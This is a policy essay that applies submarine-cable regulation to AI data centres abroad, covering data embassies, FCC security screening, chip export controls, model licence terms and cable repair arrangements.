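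Some customer states want a data embassy, which is a data centre in one country that operates under another country's law. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* traces the idea to a 2017 agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg. Estonia keeps copies of government data in Luxembourg so that the state can keep working if it loses its servers at home.

Saudi Arabia has proposed to offer this arrangement to governments and companies generally. Its draft Global AI Hub Law, published in April 2025, would create three types of hub, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025). In a private hub, for example, a guest country would run the data centre itself. The consultation closed on 14 May 2025, but the law was still a draft under review in June 2026, as Across Africa News' *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026) noted. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's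 New Digital Economy* (2026), published in July, does not include it in a list of that year's new Saudi AI policies. A drafter should therefore treat the law as a proposal, though operators have not waited for it. Amazon said in August 2026 that its first Saudi cloud region would open in December, and that with the state-owned company HUMAIN it would make up to 50 megawatts available in the country's first AI Zone by 2028, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026).

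A data embassy would legally protect the records of the hospitals in the running example, but it would not keep their AI service running. The host could still cut the electricity without entering the building. Estonia's backup also consists of the state's own data, whereas the hospitals depend on a model and chips that belong to the operator. The embassy agreement would need a separate promise from the operator to keep providing both.

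### Why a host might limit its own power

A state that limits its power over a data centre it hosts gains no reciprocal right, so it needs another reason to accept the limits. One possible reason comes from a World Bank trade model. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) compares production costs in 85 countries to examine whether developing countries with cheap electricity could export computing.

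Production costs differ between countries by only 12 to 20%, because hardware makes up about 90% of the cost of a unit of computing and chips cost much the same everywhere. The model then adds the cost of serving a foreign buyer. It treats network delay as a loss of part of the product in transit, and it adds a further premium for distrust between the two countries. If a host can produce computing 15% more cheaply than the buyer could at home, a distrust premium of 18% cancels the whole advantage, because 0.85 × 1.18 is slightly more than 1.

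Several developing countries are among the cheapest producers in the model until Lokshin adds these premiums, which remove nearly all of their potential exports to rich countries. If a local operator pays ten percentage points more for capital than a large Western cloud company, each hour of chip time costs about $0.29 more, roughly four times the spread in electricity costs among the 20 cheapest producers. Lokshin concludes that the binding constraint is institutional credibility, by which he means enforceable rules on data, stable regulation, reliable power contracts, access to finance and political alignment with buyers.

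The pattern of investment is consistent with this conclusion but does not prove it. Kyrgyzstan is potentially the cheapest producer, yet it has 5 megawatts of capacity and almost no foreign investment in data centres. Malaysia, India and Brazil, which attract the most among developing countries, rank in the middle on cost. But their economies are also far larger than Kyrgyzstan's, and operators may want to be near customers there. The results also depend on the size of the distrust premiums, which are hard to measure.

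Speed may currently matter more than trust or cost. TeleGeography reports waits of four years or longer to get power for a data centre. GZERO Media (2026) explains in an article on Trinidad and Tobago's appeal to developers that training can go wherever there is enough electricity, land and connectivity. A host that can connect a site within a year might attract a training centre despite a weak reputation. Lokshin's argument is stronger for inference, because foreign hospitals and banks would depend on the site every day. A host that commits in the licence not to seize the building or cut off foreign users offers something buyers value more than cheap electricity.

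### The neighbours' consent

A national government can usually get a cable landing approved, because the station needs only a plot near the shore, a modest power supply and coastal permits, and few people notice it afterwards. A data centre needs so much power, water and land that its neighbours' consent is much harder to get. A cluster of 100,000 chips requires 130 to 180 megawatts, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), which puts the cost of a one-gigawatt site at almost $40 billion. That is up to a hundred times the cost of a large trans-Pacific cable, which is typically $400 million or more by CCIA's figures.

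The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, as Enlit World reported in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). In November 2026 the agency projected 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. At full power, the data centre in the running example would use almost 1% of the 2025 total. In its *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025), the World Bank expects well-planned sites to bring growth and jobs, but warns that data centres can strain the grid and raise land prices.

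On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) records a single win for the industry, in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution. The votes probably overstate national opposition, because campaigners tend to force ballots where opposition is already strong. But operators need particular sites, and a customer state cannot rely on a hosting agreement that a town can overturn the following year.

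Cable law offers little guidance on getting local consent for data centres. When the US Navy stopped the cable ship *Colonia*, the dispute was between governments and companies, and neither side needed Miami Beach's consent. The closest cable precedent is Australia's practice of deciding in advance where cables should go. A host government could similarly debate possible sites with residents first, choose a few with enough power and water, and only then invite operators to apply.

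### Licence terms for the 500-megawatt site

Suppose the host state is ready to license the foreign operator's data centre, and the customer state's hospitals, banks and ministries need 40 of its 500 megawatts. A licence built from cable practice might contain these terms:

1. The licence covers one site of up to 500 megawatts, connected to at least two landing stations.
2. It takes effect when the local council has approved the site and the operator has signed contracts for power and water. The operator pays for new grid lines.
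3. Everyone who owns 5% or more of the site joins the application, and the operator reports any later sale.
4. The licence lasts 25 years, like an American cable licence. The operator will replace the chips several times in that period, so the terms refer to megawatts and service levels, not to particular machines.
5. Foreign customers may buy rights to capacity for 15 years, modelled on the IRU. The rights for the 40 megawatts remain valid if someone else buys the data centre.
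6. The host may buy up to 25 megawatts at cost. Anything it has not taken up after a year goes back on the market.
7. In a power shortage the host may order the operator to use less electricity, but the 40 megawatts are the last to go.
8. The customer state's law governs its hospitals' and ministries' records. The host's police may enter the building to deal with a fire or a crime, but may copy those records only with the customer state's consent.
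9. The host may revoke the licence only after notice and a hearing, as under the 1921 Act, and must then give customers 12 months to move.
10. In a war the host may take over the site, as India may take over a cable licensee's network, but must compensate customers who lose their service.
11. Each year the operator reports its total capacity and who holds long-term rights to it.

Both governments could accept most of this in a good year. In a bad year, the host would find it harder to keep the terms on shortages, records and revocation, because they protect people abroad at the expense of its own voters. The host's legislature can also change a licence, so the customer state would want the same promises in an agreement between the two governments.

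If the data centre's operator also builds cables, as the largest ones do, the customer state can make its consent to the next landing depend on guaranteed capacity at the data centre. Hughes used the same tactic against a foreign monopoly in 1922. It works only for a country on a route that companies want, and only when a new cable or a renewal is due. Besch and colleagues list five African countries, including Liberia and the Gambia, that have a single cable landing, and any of them would lose more than the operator by turning away a second cable.

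## Screening foreign owners and equipment for security risks

Secretary Hughes kept a cable out of Miami in 1922 because he objected to a foreign monopoly. American officials now reject cables mainly because they fear that a foreign government could tap them or shut them off. They still rely on the security clause of the 1921 Act, and the security screening based on it is the most elaborate any country applies to cables. American controls on AI chips use a very similar procedure.

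### From application to decision

A company that wants to land a cable in the United States applies to the FCC. If a foreign owner holds at least 10% of the applicant, or controls it, the FCC generally refers the application to Team Telecom, a group of security agencies. The Attorney General chairs the group, and the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security are members. The 10% threshold comes from the FCC's *Accelerating Submarine Cable Deployment* (2026), a draft of the order the agency adopted three weeks later. The announcement of the vote, FCC (2026), says more loosely that all cable applications go to Team Telecom.

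The applicant answers standard questions about its owners and operations when it files. Team Telecom then has 120 days for an initial review and can take another 90 for a second one. The 120 days begin only when the chair decides that the answers are complete, so the process can last much longer than 210 days. Team Telecom can raise no objection, recommend refusal, or negotiate a mitigation agreement, in which the company accepts security conditions that the agencies monitor.

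These agreements can be intrusive. Google, Meta and the Philippine carrier PLDT signed one for the Apricot cable in December 2024. It lets the agencies require the owners to suspend a customer's access or disconnect its equipment if the agencies suspect that the customer has broken its security obligations and the problem persists. The FCC makes compliance a condition of the licence, so a company that breaches the agreement can lose its right to operate the cable.

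### Pacific Light

The Pacific Light Cable Network shows what happens when Team Telecom objects. Google, Facebook (now Meta) and the Hong Kong company Pacific Light Data Communication announced the cable in 2016 and applied for a licence in 2017. It was to run about 13,000 kilometres from Los Angeles to Hong Kong, with branches to Taiwan and the Philippines. Google and Facebook would each own one of its six fibre pairs, and the Hong Kong company would own the other four. While the application was pending, Dr. Peng, a Beijing telecoms group, bought the Hong Kong company.

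In June 2020 Team Telecom recommended that the FCC refuse the Hong Kong link and allow the links to Taiwan and the Philippines. It cited Dr. Peng's ties to Chinese intelligence and security services, Chinese laws that oblige companies to cooperate with the state, and Hong Kong's shrinking autonomy. It also argued that the cable would make Hong Kong a bigger hub and so bring more traffic between the United States and the rest of Asia through territory China controls. Because that last objection did not concern the cable's ownership, the companies could not have resolved it by finding another partner.

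The builders had already laid most of the cable, and Google had obtained temporary permission in April 2020 to use the link to Taiwan. In August the companies withdrew the original application, so the FCC never ruled on the Hong Kong link. Google and Facebook applied again for the other two links. Team Telecom recommended approval in December 2021, after both companies signed mitigation agreements that required them to assess the risk to sensitive data every year, be able to stop traffic within 24 hours, and look for ways to spread their Asian connections over more countries. The FCC then licensed the cable, which went into service without the Hong Kong link.

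Blocking the Hong Kong landing was a fairly narrow security measure, since the two American companies still got a working cable to Asia. But the procedure was poor. The applicants could not have learned from any published rule in 2017 that a Hong Kong landing would be rejected, and they spent three years and a great deal of money before they found out.

### Who may not own a cable

Under its August 2025 order, the FCC now presumes that it should refuse an application from anyone whom a foreign adversary owns, controls or can direct, or who is under an adversary's jurisdiction. The Commerce Department lists the adversaries as China (including Hong Kong), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Maduro government of Venezuela. A 10% stake can count as ownership. The same presumption applies to companies on the FCC's Covered List of equipment and services that it considers a security threat,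 and to companies that have lost an FCC licence on security grounds. It also applies to any cable from the United States to an adversary country, whoever owns the cable. Applicants may try to overcome the presumption.

Under the same order, licensees may not sell or lease capacity in a way that would let an adversary-controlled company install or run its own terminal equipment (SLTE) on the cable. New applicants must certify that the cable will contain nothing on the Covered List, and existing licensees with adversary ties must file an annual report.

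Some of these rules took effect only on 8 July 2026. According to the FCC's *The Office of International Affairs Provides Filing Instructions* (2026), companies with older licences had until 8 September to submit the exact position of each cable, including the parts off other countries and the landing stations there. The FCC keeps the positions of the stations and the stretches near shore confidential. The United States thus learns the precise location of installations on foreign soil, and the rule gives the governments concerned nothing in return.

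### Licensing the machines at the end

Owners of a modern cable often sell dark fibre, which is fibre with no light passing through it. The buyer attaches its own submarine line terminal equipment (SLTE) to carry its traffic, and several buyers can share one fibre by dividing up the spectrum of light. Because the old rules covered the cable's principal owners, a buyer of dark fibre could operate what was in effect a private cable to the United States without review, possibly using equipment in a data centre far inland.

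The FCC's second order, of June 2026, requires these buyers to have a licence. The agency based its authority on the word "operate" in the 1921 Act, which requires a licence to "land or operate" a cable. The draft order cites a 1921 Webster's dictionary that defines "operate" as causing something to perform certain work. The FCC concluded that whoever owns or runs the SLTE operates the cable, because a cable does no work until that equipment turns its light into signals.

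Owners and operators receive the blanket licence automatically unless the 2025 disqualifications cover them, so most do not need to apply. Licence holders must file annual reports on capacity, and write and maintain plans to protect the equipment against hackers and intruders. Adversary-controlled companies that already have equipment on American cables may keep it for now but must report on it every year.

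A hosting state has the same problem with data centres. It may screen the company that owns the building but know nothing about a tenant who installs racks of chips in part of it and controls them from abroad. An automatic licence with a duty to report would help the state identify such tenants with little burden on those that pose no risk.

### Equipment, services and a concession on repair

The June 2026 order also extends the bans beyond Covered List products to a much wider range of equipment and services. Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Establishes New Submarine Cable Licensing Requirements, Seeks Comment on Additional Measures* (2026) explains that a cable may not contain principal equipment if an adversary-controlled company handled any major stage of its production, including design. Licensees may not buy services from such companies, or from any company that can access the cable's systems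 from an adversary country. They must also prevent their customers, and those customers' own customers, from giving Covered List companies control of terminal equipment.

The FCC allowed one large exception. A licensee whose cable breaks at sea may use an otherwise forbidden repair company if it notifies the agency within 30 days and states, among other things, whether the crew included citizens of adversary countries. The FCC acknowledges in the draft that these companies may be the only repairers available in some regions, such as the Pacific. It refused to extend the exception to laying new cables, because builders plan that work well ahead and can choose a contractor. It also dropped a proposal to make existing licensees remove Covered List equipment, agreeing with companies that this would be costly and disruptive.

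The official notice, FCC (2026), made the rules effective on 25 September 2026 but postponed the most important sections indefinitely, pending a further announcement. Those sections cover the licence for terminal equipment, the new certifications and the fast track for trusted applicants.

### The ten standards

Applicants on the fast track skip referral to Team Telecom. They have to certify, in the final version that Greenberg Traurig summarises, that:

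1. they hold a licence granted since November 2020 that is subject to a mitigation agreement, and have no new owner with 10% or more since their last review;
2. no adversary-controlled company owns even a small share of the cable, finances it, or has a partnership that might affect its running;
3. no senior official is adversary-controlled or will work on the cable from an adversary country;
4. they will prohibit customers, at every remove, from giving an adversary-controlled company terminal equipment on the cable;
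5. they will report who holds long-term rights and leases within 60 days of opening, and then every year;
6. the cable will not connect directly to one that an adversary-controlled company owns or that lands in an adversary country;
7. they will meet enhanced cybersecurity and physical security standards;
8. they will report specified security incidents within 72 hours;
9. they will apply heightened controls on who can enter the sites and log in to the systems;
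10. they will accept continuing monitoring and enforcement.

Every member of a consortium has to meet all ten requirements. Under the draft, Team Telecom has 30 days to object and must identify a credible concern specific to the applicant or the cable. The FCC may still refer an application on its own initiative, but says it will do so only in "narrow and compelling circumstances".

Carr (2026), in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, promises applicants with strong security "a glide path" to approval. Only companies that Team Telecom has already examined qualify, so a new African or Pacific operator with no ownership concerns cannot use it, while Google and Meta probably can. The draft was narrower because it counted only mitigation agreements from the previous five years. A company that used the fast track, and so signed no new agreement, could eventually have become ineligible. The final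 text fixes this by counting fast-track licences too from 2028. Greenberg Traurig also expects the standards to favour companies with stable, simple ownership over cables with many partners.

### What the AI industry asked for

AI companies disagreed about whether the FCC should license terminal equipment. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote to the FCC in January 2026 to support licensing. It warned that a hostile owner of fibre could tap it passively or "degrade performance, or power down infrastructure supporting AI workloads". Microsoft, which owns cables as well as data centres, opposed the licence and proposed that owners of terminal equipment instead notify the FCC and certify their compliance. It supported the fast track but wanted clearer limits on the FCC's discretion to refer applications anyway.

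Microsoft also argued that it could not police customers with whom it had no contract. It said that if one of them broke the rule, Microsoft could only suspend or end the service, which would hurt others further down the chain. The FCC kept the requirement but will not hold licensees strictly liable if they have investigated with substantial diligence. It rejected Microsoft's request that the government share threat alerts with trusted providers because the request was outside the scope of the proceeding.

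The difference between the two companies fits their interests fairly closely. Anthropic buys much of its computing from companies that own cables, so an attack on the cables would hurt it, but it would do little of the paperwork. An industry group, the International Connectivity Coalition, told the FCC that Anthropic's letter contained technical errors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Gets Subsea Cable Security Wrong, Coalition Tells FCC* (2026). The FCC put off any further requirements aimed specifically at AI.

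### Spies, paperwork and a divided network

Supporters of the exclusions warn about what a hostile company could do. Team Telecom told the FCC that an adversary-linked company running its own terminal equipment could intercept or misroute Americans' communications. It feared the same from a proposed branch of the ARCOS-1 cable to Cuba, and advised the FCC to refuse it because a Cuban state company would have been a customer. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told the FCC in August 2026 that Beijing is creating the conditions to disrupt cables as well as dominate them. In 2025, three House Republicans asked four American technology companies about their safeguards because Chinese companies were reportedly still maintaining cables, according to Marine Link's *US Lawmakers Tech CEOs to Address Security Concerns About Subsea Cables* (2025).

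The Chinese government sees the US rules as protectionist. Global Times' *Politicizing submarine cables will limit US digital growth* (2026), an editorial in a Chinese state newspaper, accuses Washington of using security as a pretext to drive Chinese suppliers out of an industry that no country can run alone. ChinaTechNews' *FCC Tightens Grasp on Submarine Cable Oversight Amid Rising Security Concerns* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry also condemned the final rules. The editorial has an obvious commercial motive, but the FCC concedes part of the argument by making an exception for repairs.

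Scholars worry more about the shape of the network than about either side's motives. The Balsillie paper on weaponized interdependence attributes much of the system's reliability to its spare routes. If each bloc lands cables only in friendly countries, each has fewer of them to use when several cables break at once. Exclusion may also protect less than it appears to. A message from the United States to Hong Kong now passes through Japan, Taiwan or another intermediate country first, but it still ends up in Hong Kong. The United States has gained control over the equipment at its own end of the cable and over traffic bound for the rest of Asia, but not over what happens to that message on arrival.

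Companies object to the burden of screening. *Comments to the FCC Regarding Submarine Cable Landing Licenses* (2025), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, argued that years-long reviews raise costs and discourage companies from landing cables in the United States, which weakens security. INCOMPAS (2026), a telecoms trade association, asked the FCC to finish its count of who owns terminal equipment before adding requirements. That seems reasonable, because the FCC ordered the count in August 2025 and in June 2026 was still planning to begin it "in the near future". Federal agencies were also divided. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA not Sold on New Licensing for Subsea Cable Terminals* (2026) reports that the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecoms agency, urged limits such as a safe harbour for trusted vendors, while Homeland Security saw no significant extra burden on large operators.

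### What the screening costs in time and routes

Delay is the easiest effect of screening to measure, because the FCC's file numbers appear to contain the date of each application and the FCC has disclosed when the owners of several cables signed their security agreements.

| Cable | Application | Security agreement | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific Light, without Hong Kong | August 2020 | December 2021 | 16 months |
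| Bifrost | December 2022 | December 2024 | 24 months |
| Apricot | July 2022 | December 2024 | 29 months |
| Anjana | April 2023 | December 2025 (provisional) | 31 months |

The licence for Meta's transatlantic cable Anjana was still pending in May 2026, according to an FCC (2026) notice, and Meta was running the cable on temporary authority tied to the provisional agreement. These four cables belong to large companies, and the figures include the time the companies took to answer questions and negotiate, so the figures do not show how long an average review lasts. The NTIA says reviews have become faster. For six recent applications, Team Telecom started its initial review an average of 22 days after referral, but most of the delay in the table probably came after the initial review began.

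Cable routes have changed, but it is hard to tell how much of the change screening caused. Besides Pacific Light, investors withdrew applications for two more cables from the United States to Hong Kong, the Bay to Bay Express in 2020 and Hong Kong–Americas in 2021. Newer cables across the Pacific have landed in places such as the Philippines, Indonesia and Guam instead. But slow Chinese permits in the South China Sea also push builders toward these routes, and nobody knows how many would have chosen Hong Kong if the US government had allowed it. The cost is even harder to isolate, because a cable that takes a different route also serves different customers.

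### Exporting chips to a foreign data centre

Data centres abroad need no American landing licence, but they usually need chips that are American or made with American technology, and the US Commerce Department can block the export of those chips. Since October 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China and more than 40 other countries, including the Gulf states, or to any company headquartered in China, wherever it builds. As with cables, the control depends on the owner as well as the location, so it covers a Chinese operator's data centre in Malaysia but not an American operator's there.

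A US rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export AI chips to most of the world and capped how many most countries could receive. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The 2023 licensing requirements remained, with conditions that vary by case.

The most fully published conditions are those of a 2024 programme that lets approved data centres receive chips without a licence for each shipment. To join, an operator must describe its owners, customers, network and security, and agree to visits by American officials and regular reporting. Officials also consider assurances from the host government. The programme is a fast track like the FCC's, but it is open to operators that have never been through a review.

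The US has approved large deals through individual licences. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised two Gulf companies, G42 in the UAE and HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. At 130 to 180 megawatts per 100,000 chips, each company's allowance would need roughly 45 to 65 megawatts. The 500-megawatt site in the running example would need perhaps eight to eleven times as many chips, so its operator would depend on continued US approval for years.

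In January 2026 the department also relaxed its policy towards China itself. It replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. Among other conditions, the buyer must have procedures to prevent misuse, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. The department could therefore consider the conduct of a Chinese buyer of these chips, whereas a Chinese owner of a cable faces a presumption against it from the start. American export policy has changed nearly every year since 2022, so a drafter who copies one of its conditions should note the date and check whether it still applies.

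Chip export controls are less transparent than cable licensing and lose force over time, and both differences matter for shared rules. Anyone can read Anjana's provisional security agreement on the FCC's website, but American law keeps individual export licences largely confidential. A government that wants to know what a Gulf operator promised has to rely on press releases or on the operator. The FCC can revoke a landing licence at any point in its term, while the Commerce Department has the most power before the chips leave the factory. Afterwards it can threaten to withhold the next generation, which is a serious threat only while no other country makes comparable chips.

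### A screening rule for more than one side

Much of the cable procedure would work for data centres. If the customer state, the host and a few of their neighbours wanted to screen data-centre operators jointly, they could publish their standards before anyone builds, which would spare applicants what happened to the Pacific Light partners. They could clear a familiar operator quickly and require annual reports from it. The objection procedure is worth copying almost word for word, because an agency that must name a specific concern within 30 days cannot delay an application out of general suspicion. A refusal may still rest on secret intelligence, and the states would have to accept that they cannot always see each other's evidence.

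The exclusions are a different matter. They depend on a list of six adversaries that one government wrote and can change, and no government on the list would sign a rule that bars its own companies by name. Nor would many others, if joining meant giving up cheaper Chinese equipment on Washington's judgement. Some of the American rules can be rewritten so that they turn on conduct instead of nationality:

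| American cable rule | Shared rule for data centres |
|---|---|
| A new owner with 10% ends eligibility for the fast track | The same |
| Incidents go to American agencies within 72 hours | Incidents go to the host and customer states within 72 hours |
| No owners from listed countries | No owners who hide who controls them, and special conditions for any owner whose government can secretly order it to copy data or cut off customers |
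| No equipment from listed countries | Independent inspection of important equipment, whoever made it |
| Licensees police their customers' customers | Anyone who installs or controls chips on the site registers directly |

The condition on secret orders would affect American operators as well as Chinese ones, since both countries have laws that compel companies to hand over data held abroad. The US government would dislike that, but the operators would face conditions rather than a ban. For example, hospitals in the customer state could hold the encryption keys to their stored records, and the operator could keep spare capacity in a country beyond its own government's reach. These measures protect the hospitals against any government, including one that is friendly today.

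Security officials would object that such neutrality is artificial. In their view, Dr. Peng was a risk because of the state behind it, and a company with the same paperwork from a friendlier country would not have been. Inspection cannot fully answer this objection, because a supplier can add a hidden weakness in a later software update. Each state would therefore need to keep its own power to refuse an operator on intelligence grounds, outside the shared rule and under its own name. The shared rule would then cover the many operators about whom members do not seriously disagree. If one member refused an operator that the others had cleared, the others could still accept it in their own territory.

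An operator's owners can change after it passes review, just as Pacific Light's changed while its application was pending. A shared rule should therefore reopen the review whenever someone acquires 10% of the operator or the power to direct it. The customer state's contract should let the hospitals leave without penalty if the new owner fails that review.

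## Reporting faults and restoring service

A fishing net can cut off a cable's signal even if the cable has passed every security review. The cable's owners then have to find the fault, warn their customers and send a ship to the spot. Cable owners do this about 200 times a year worldwide, mostly under private contracts that governments had no part in writing. The companies that run AI data centres appear to have no comparable arrangement with one another, although the hospitals in the running example would need them to have one.

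### The record

Cable owners carried out an average of 199 repairs a year from 2013 to 2024, according to ICPC figures cited in *Strengthening Subsea Cable Resilience Through Protection and Restoration* (Panayamadam, 2026). Total cable length grew by 77% over that period, so repairs per kilometre fell by more than 40%. Engineers have become better at choosing routes and burying cable. In Europe, companies have also worked more closely with fishermen and retired two old cables that ran through heavily fished shallows, according to Kavanagh's *Another 'Twist' on Subsea Cable Repair*.

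Fishing gear and anchors cause most faults. TeleGeography's *You've Read a Lot on Cable Breaks Lately* puts their share at two-thirds, while the ITU advisory body's final report puts it above 80%, according to Sofia Connect's *ITU's submarine cable resilience report puts numbers on a problem* (2026). Constable, Mauldin and Burdette (2025) report in *The Future of Submarine Cable Maintenance* that about half of all faults are shunt faults, in which the cable is not severed but damaged insulation disrupts the power supply to its amplifiers. Engineers can often keep traffic moving by feeding power from both ends until a repair ship arrives.

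The world's roughly 600 cable systems each need a repair about once every three years on average, but repairs are very unevenly distributed. Slightly more than half take place in Southeast Asia, while the cables that reach the United Kingdom need seven to ten a year in total. The two cables to Taiwan's Matsu islands were cut 27 times between 2018 and 2022, according to CircleID's *Submarine Cable Resilience Faces Growing Threats From Aging Fleets and Concentrated Ownership*.

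Repairs have become slower to start. The average wait rose from under 20 days in 2012 to over 50 in 2024, by the advisory body's figures. Some of those repairs were not urgent, because a cable with a shunt fault may still be working. Even so, the time to restore a cable varies enormously:

| Repair | Time to restore | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Irish Sea, typical | About a week | Short voyage |
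| Mid-Atlantic, typical | 15 to 17 days | Long voyage, deep water |
| One cable near Taiwan | Late January to early March | The ship took several weeks to arrive |
| Six cables in the Luzon Strait, 2006 | 49 days, with 11 ships | An earthquake broke them together |
| Four cables off Vietnam | Six months | Several breaks at once |
| Three cables in the Red Sea, 2024 | Seven months | War |

Industry witnesses gave the typical Atlantic times and the Red Sea figure at a British parliamentary hearing, published as the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *Oral evidence* (2025). Lawfare describes the Luzon and Vietnam repairs.

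Estimates of the world's cable ship fleet range from 50 to just under 70, partly because some ships mainly lay new cable. TeleGeography counts 62. Repair ships are on average 20 years old, according to Digital Watch's *Panel 1*, and last about 40. Constable and colleagues expect annual repairs to rise by 36% between 2025 and 2040. They calculate that owners must replace 15 maintenance ships by 2040 and may need at least five more in Asia, at a total cost of roughly $3 billion. A new ship takes about three years to build, but its specialist crew can take ten years to train, so a government that orders ships after a crisis begins will be too late.

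### From the alarm to the splice

A repair usually goes like this:

1. The owner's network operations centre sees the signal fail or weaken. Engineers estimate the distance to the fault, often by timing the light that reflects back from it, and the owner calls its maintenance provider.
2. The ship loads spare cable and prepares to sail. Under the main Atlantic agreement it must leave port within 24 hours of the call.
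3. The owner or the ship's operator applies for any permits the coastal state requires.
4. The ship sails to the fault at about 12 knots. The average voyage takes seven to eight days.
5. The crew drags a hook along the seabed, catches the cable and raises it to the deck. They cut out the damaged part and splice in a new length.
6. Engineers on shore test the cable, and the crew lowers it back to the seabed.

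The ship stays almost still for two or three days while the crew works, which makes it vulnerable to bad weather and an easy target in a war. Spare cable is rarely in short supply. Atlantic cable owners told the agreement's chairman, Alasdair Wilkie, that they had enough for 10 to 20 repairs on each system, and they keep it in depots at both ends.

Getting a permit can take longer than the voyage. A ship needs the coastal state's consent to work in its territorial sea. Kavanagh reads the UNCLOS freedom to lay cables in the exclusive economic zone as a basis for repairing them there too, but many governments ask for a permit anyway. Wilkie told the committee that permits can take weeks in Canada and that Spain and Portugal have become very slow to issue them. India requires companies to post a corporate bond. A slow permit at one end of a cable prolongs the outage for users at the other end,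 even if their own government acted quickly.

Ireland accidentally created such a problem with a 2021 planning law, which left it unclear whether cable owners now needed a licence for repairs in the exclusive economic zone. Owners had long repaired cables in the territorial sea after simply notifying the authorities. The government has since told its maritime regulator that emergency repairs need no licence, and has promised to amend the law. Other states could copy this exemption, which the ITU advisory body also favours, without negotiating with anyone.

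ICPC (2026) puts some pressure on slow governments by comparing how long repairs take to start in different jurisdictions. The data come from the maintenance agreements, and the ICPC removes the names of cables and operators. It sends the comparison to people who request it and give a reason, so a government can find out how it ranks, but a public ranking would probably embarrass more governments into acting.

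### Sharing the ships

An idle repair ship can cost tens of thousands of dollars a day, so it makes little sense for an owner whose cable breaks once in three years to keep its own. Companies have shared ships since 1965, when owners in the Atlantic set up what is now the Atlantic Cable Maintenance & Repair Agreement (ACMA).

Under a consortium agreement like ACMA, each owner pays an annual standing charge, proportional to the length of its cable in the zone, to keep ships and crews on call. An owner that needs a repair also pays the ship's running costs for that job. Everyone's standing charge falls when owners add cable to the zone and rises when they retire it. Since about 2015, two companies that also make and lay cables, SubCom and Alcatel Submarine Networks, have sold a private alternative. Each customer negotiates its own price, and the provider bears the loss if too few sign up. Both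 kinds of agreement usually last five years and let the ships take other work when they aren't needed for repairs.

The agreements also set the order of repairs. A cable that has lost all its traffic is repaired before one that still works, and after that whoever called first usually has priority. Owners can agree on a different order, and in the Caribbean they have put an island's only cable ahead of others. When a dragged anchor broke three telecommunications cables off the Isles of Scilly in 2016, ACMA and the private provider worked on them at the same time with three ships.

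These arrangements work because the owners, though they compete for customers, all expect to need the same ship eventually and cannot predict when. Owners also do not have to reveal what their cables carry. Any ship that can lay a cable can also repair one, so a rival's ship is nearly as useful to an owner as its own.

The economics of repair are less secure. In the survey by Constable and colleagues, 61% of network owners and 70% of maintenance providers doubted that the present ships could serve the industry for the next 15 years. Mick McGovern of Alcatel Submarine Networks told the British committee that repair work alone would not pay for the ships in the Atlantic, and called the business "fragile". An agreement can look efficient because it keeps charges low by delaying new ships, but only until the old ones wear out.

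War can also keep repair ships from reaching a fault. In early 2024 three cables broke in the Red Sea, where the damaged cargo ship *Rubymar* had dragged its anchor. McGovern's company could not insure its ships to go there. Another provider spent five months negotiating access with the warring parties and two more months completing the repairs. Wilkie told the committee that ACMA's ships would not go into a war zone like that one without military help.

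### The Ireland–UK reporting protocol

Ireland has about 14 international cables, most of which run to Britain. The EU's expert group on cables calls this dependence a significant risk. Malcolm and Chapsos (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Subsea Infrastructure*, count about 64 telecommunications cables connected to the UK. A serious fault on a cable between the two countries would be a problem for both governments, so they have good reason to tell each other about it quickly.

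Ireland and the UK agreed in March 2025 to work together on maritime security. Officials began to improve their emergency procedures for severe cable disruption, according to *Letter to Baroness Stuart* from DSIT, the British technology ministry. The first test was Eastern Pearl, a joint exercise in Dublin in September 2026. Telecompaper's *Ireland, UK conduct joint exercise to protect undersea cables* describes it as a trial of a framework for coordinating decisions, sharing information and responding together. The governments plan more complex exercises, according to The Irish Times' *Irish-British governments conduct first joint exercise to plan for subsea cable attack* (2026). Afloat's *Ireland and UK Introduce New Subsea Cable Security Protocol* reports that they had introduced an incident-reporting protocol by 29 October.

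The protocol is too new to have a record. It addresses a weakness, because a cable owner's first duty is to call its maintenance provider, and a government may hear about the fault much later or from the press. But a minister who receives a prompt report still has no ship to send. Wilkie told the committee that the British government had no role in deciding which cable to repair first, though he was willing to discuss having one. Kavanagh says Ireland has no influence over the maintenance agreements either. The two governments could get more from the protocol if they agreed in advance with cable owners which cables matter most in an emergency.

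A similar protocol for data centres would need much faster reporting than the last section's shared screening rule, which allows 72 hours for security incidents. That may be soon enough for an investigator, but a hospital needs to know within minutes whether to switch to its backup. The protocol would also have to cover a fault with no clear equivalent in cables. An operator short of chips may quietly send requests to a smaller, weaker model, and doctors might not notice because the answers would still be fluent. The operator should have to report the substitution as it would an outage.

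### What a spare route is worth

Suppose that each cable path to the customer state is out of service 2% of the time, which is what one fault every three years and a repair time of about three weeks would produce. If the paths fail independently, the chance that all of them are down together is the product of the separate chances:

one path: 0.02 × 8,760 hours = 175 hours a year

two paths: 0.02 × 0.02 × 8,760 hours = 3.5 hours a year

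three paths: 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 8,760 hours = 0.07 hours, or about 4 minutes a year

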